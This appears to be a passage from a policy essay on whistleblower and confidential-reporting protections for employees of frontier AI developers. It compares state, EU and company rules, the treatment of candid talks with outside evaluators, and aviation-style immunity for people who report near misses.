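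### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that follow California's approach. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, but insiders there already have wider protection than those in California, because New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and allows reports of a danger to even one person. An engineer in New York would therefore not need to estimate how many people a model might kill before reporting the danger. Two colleagues who do the same work for the same company could have different rights, depending on which state's law governs their employment.

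METR (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53 both combine incident reporting with whistleblower protection. The European protection comes from a 2019 directive, which covers employees, contractors, job applicants and relatives whom an employer might punish. Covering relatives would be useful around San Francisco, where LawAI says that couples often both work in AI. Unlike SB 53, the directive also explicitly protects people who go public about an imminent danger. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where insiders can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously.

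The directive is clearer than the American laws about people who confess their own misconduct, but it gives them only limited protection. They are not liable for revealing information if they needed to reveal it to expose the breach, but national law still applies to anything else they have done. An engineer in Paris could therefore disclose confidential test results without being liable for breaking the secrecy clause in her contract, but she could still face discipline for having falsified the results.

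### Company rules

In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, included a promise that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy and would be protected from retaliation. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, which goes further than SB 53 requires.

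OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and promises to be forgiving of good-faith mistakes. That promise might reassure an engineer who had misread a test result, but it would not cover the engineer who left out two failures on purpose. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people for reporting a breach, but this would not clearly protect her from punishment for committing one.

A company could close this gap with one sentence in its policy, for example a promise not to dismiss anyone who admits to a false test result before anybody else has found it. The company would lose some freedom to punish misconduct, but it would learn which results it could not trust. The promise would be most useful before a release, when the company could still repeat the test.

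### Talking to outside reviewers

Developers increasingly let outsiders examine their safety work. OpenAI let METR do this after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by registered evaluators. These reviewers depend on employees to tell them which tests went wrong and which results look doubtful.

An employee has several reasons not to speak candidly to reviewers. The company usually decides whom the reviewers meet and may read their report before anyone else. If only three people worked on a test, a manager can easily guess which of them criticised it. The employee may also not know how the reviewers will use her answers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so a remark in an interview could lead to a government inquiry.

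SB 53 protects covered employees who talk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. A private reviewer is none of these, so an employee dismissed for being too frank with one might have no claim. Tomek Korbak says that roughly this happened to him at OpenAI after he worked with METR, though the company disputes his account. The federal bill is slightly broader because it protects reports to another person "working for the employer" who can investigate the problem. A court might decide that this includes a reviewer the company hired.

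The reviewers are also vulnerable to retaliation, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from it, even if they only help with a government investigation. A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different reviewer next time or withdraw access to its models. An employee who knows this may doubt that the reviewer will pursue concerns the developer would dislike.

Legislators could fix part of the problem by adding outside reviewers to the people employees may safely speak to. Reviewers could also choose whom to interview, meet them without managers present, and explain beforehand what the reviewers would have to pass on. Interviewing many people would make it harder to trace a criticism to one of them, and would make reviewers less likely to miss a department whose employees are frightened, as the nuclear inspectors did at first at St. Lucie.

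The engineer would probably be wise not to confess to a reviewer first. If she told her manager, SB 53 would at least treat the conversation as a protected disclosure. A reviewer could still help her without a confession by asking to see the logs of all 20 runs, but she would then lose the chance to get credit for coming forward.

### Immunity for near misses

The Canary Institute's commentary proposes that AI regulators learn from aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss "almost always qualify for immunity from discipline", though it acknowledges that the terms would have to differ for AI. It also argues that a confidential reporting office should be separate from the body that investigates accidents, and that this body should have the power to demand documents. The FRONTIER Act would set up the collection of incident reports but would not give anyone the power to demand documents.

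This description of aviation is too generous, because the FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations and does not bind the airline. Copying the scheme for AI would therefore help an engineer who accidentally misconfigured a test environment, if her employer agreed to honour it, but not one who hid failed runs.

It is also unclear what penalty a government waiver would remove. AI engineers, unlike pilots, have no licence to lose, so protecting them would require their employers to give up some power to punish them. American railways and their unions spent years arguing over the same concession.

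Confidentiality would also be harder to keep. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the pilot's name and airline from a report, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. The FRONTIER Act's top category would contain only about five companies, according to the Canary Institute. A description of an unusual failure in an unreleased model would often identify the company and sometimes the team. The office could limit its reports to general lessons or delay them for a few months, but other developers might need the details sooner to prevent the same failure.

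Immunity for companies would raise a different objection, because a developer that expected forgiveness for every incident it reported would have less reason to pay for secure test environments. SB 53 and the federal bills avoid this by making incident reports compulsory, so companies don't need immunity as an incentive to report. Compulsion works less well on individuals, because a regulator can't easily punish an engineer for failing to report something that only she knows.

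Insiders would also need to trust that the reporting office would last. The Canary Institute cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions. The board had no basis in statute, and in January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo in the middle of an investigation. If a similar body were dissolved, an engineer who had confessed to it in return for confidentiality would have to hope that whoever inherited its files would keep the promise.
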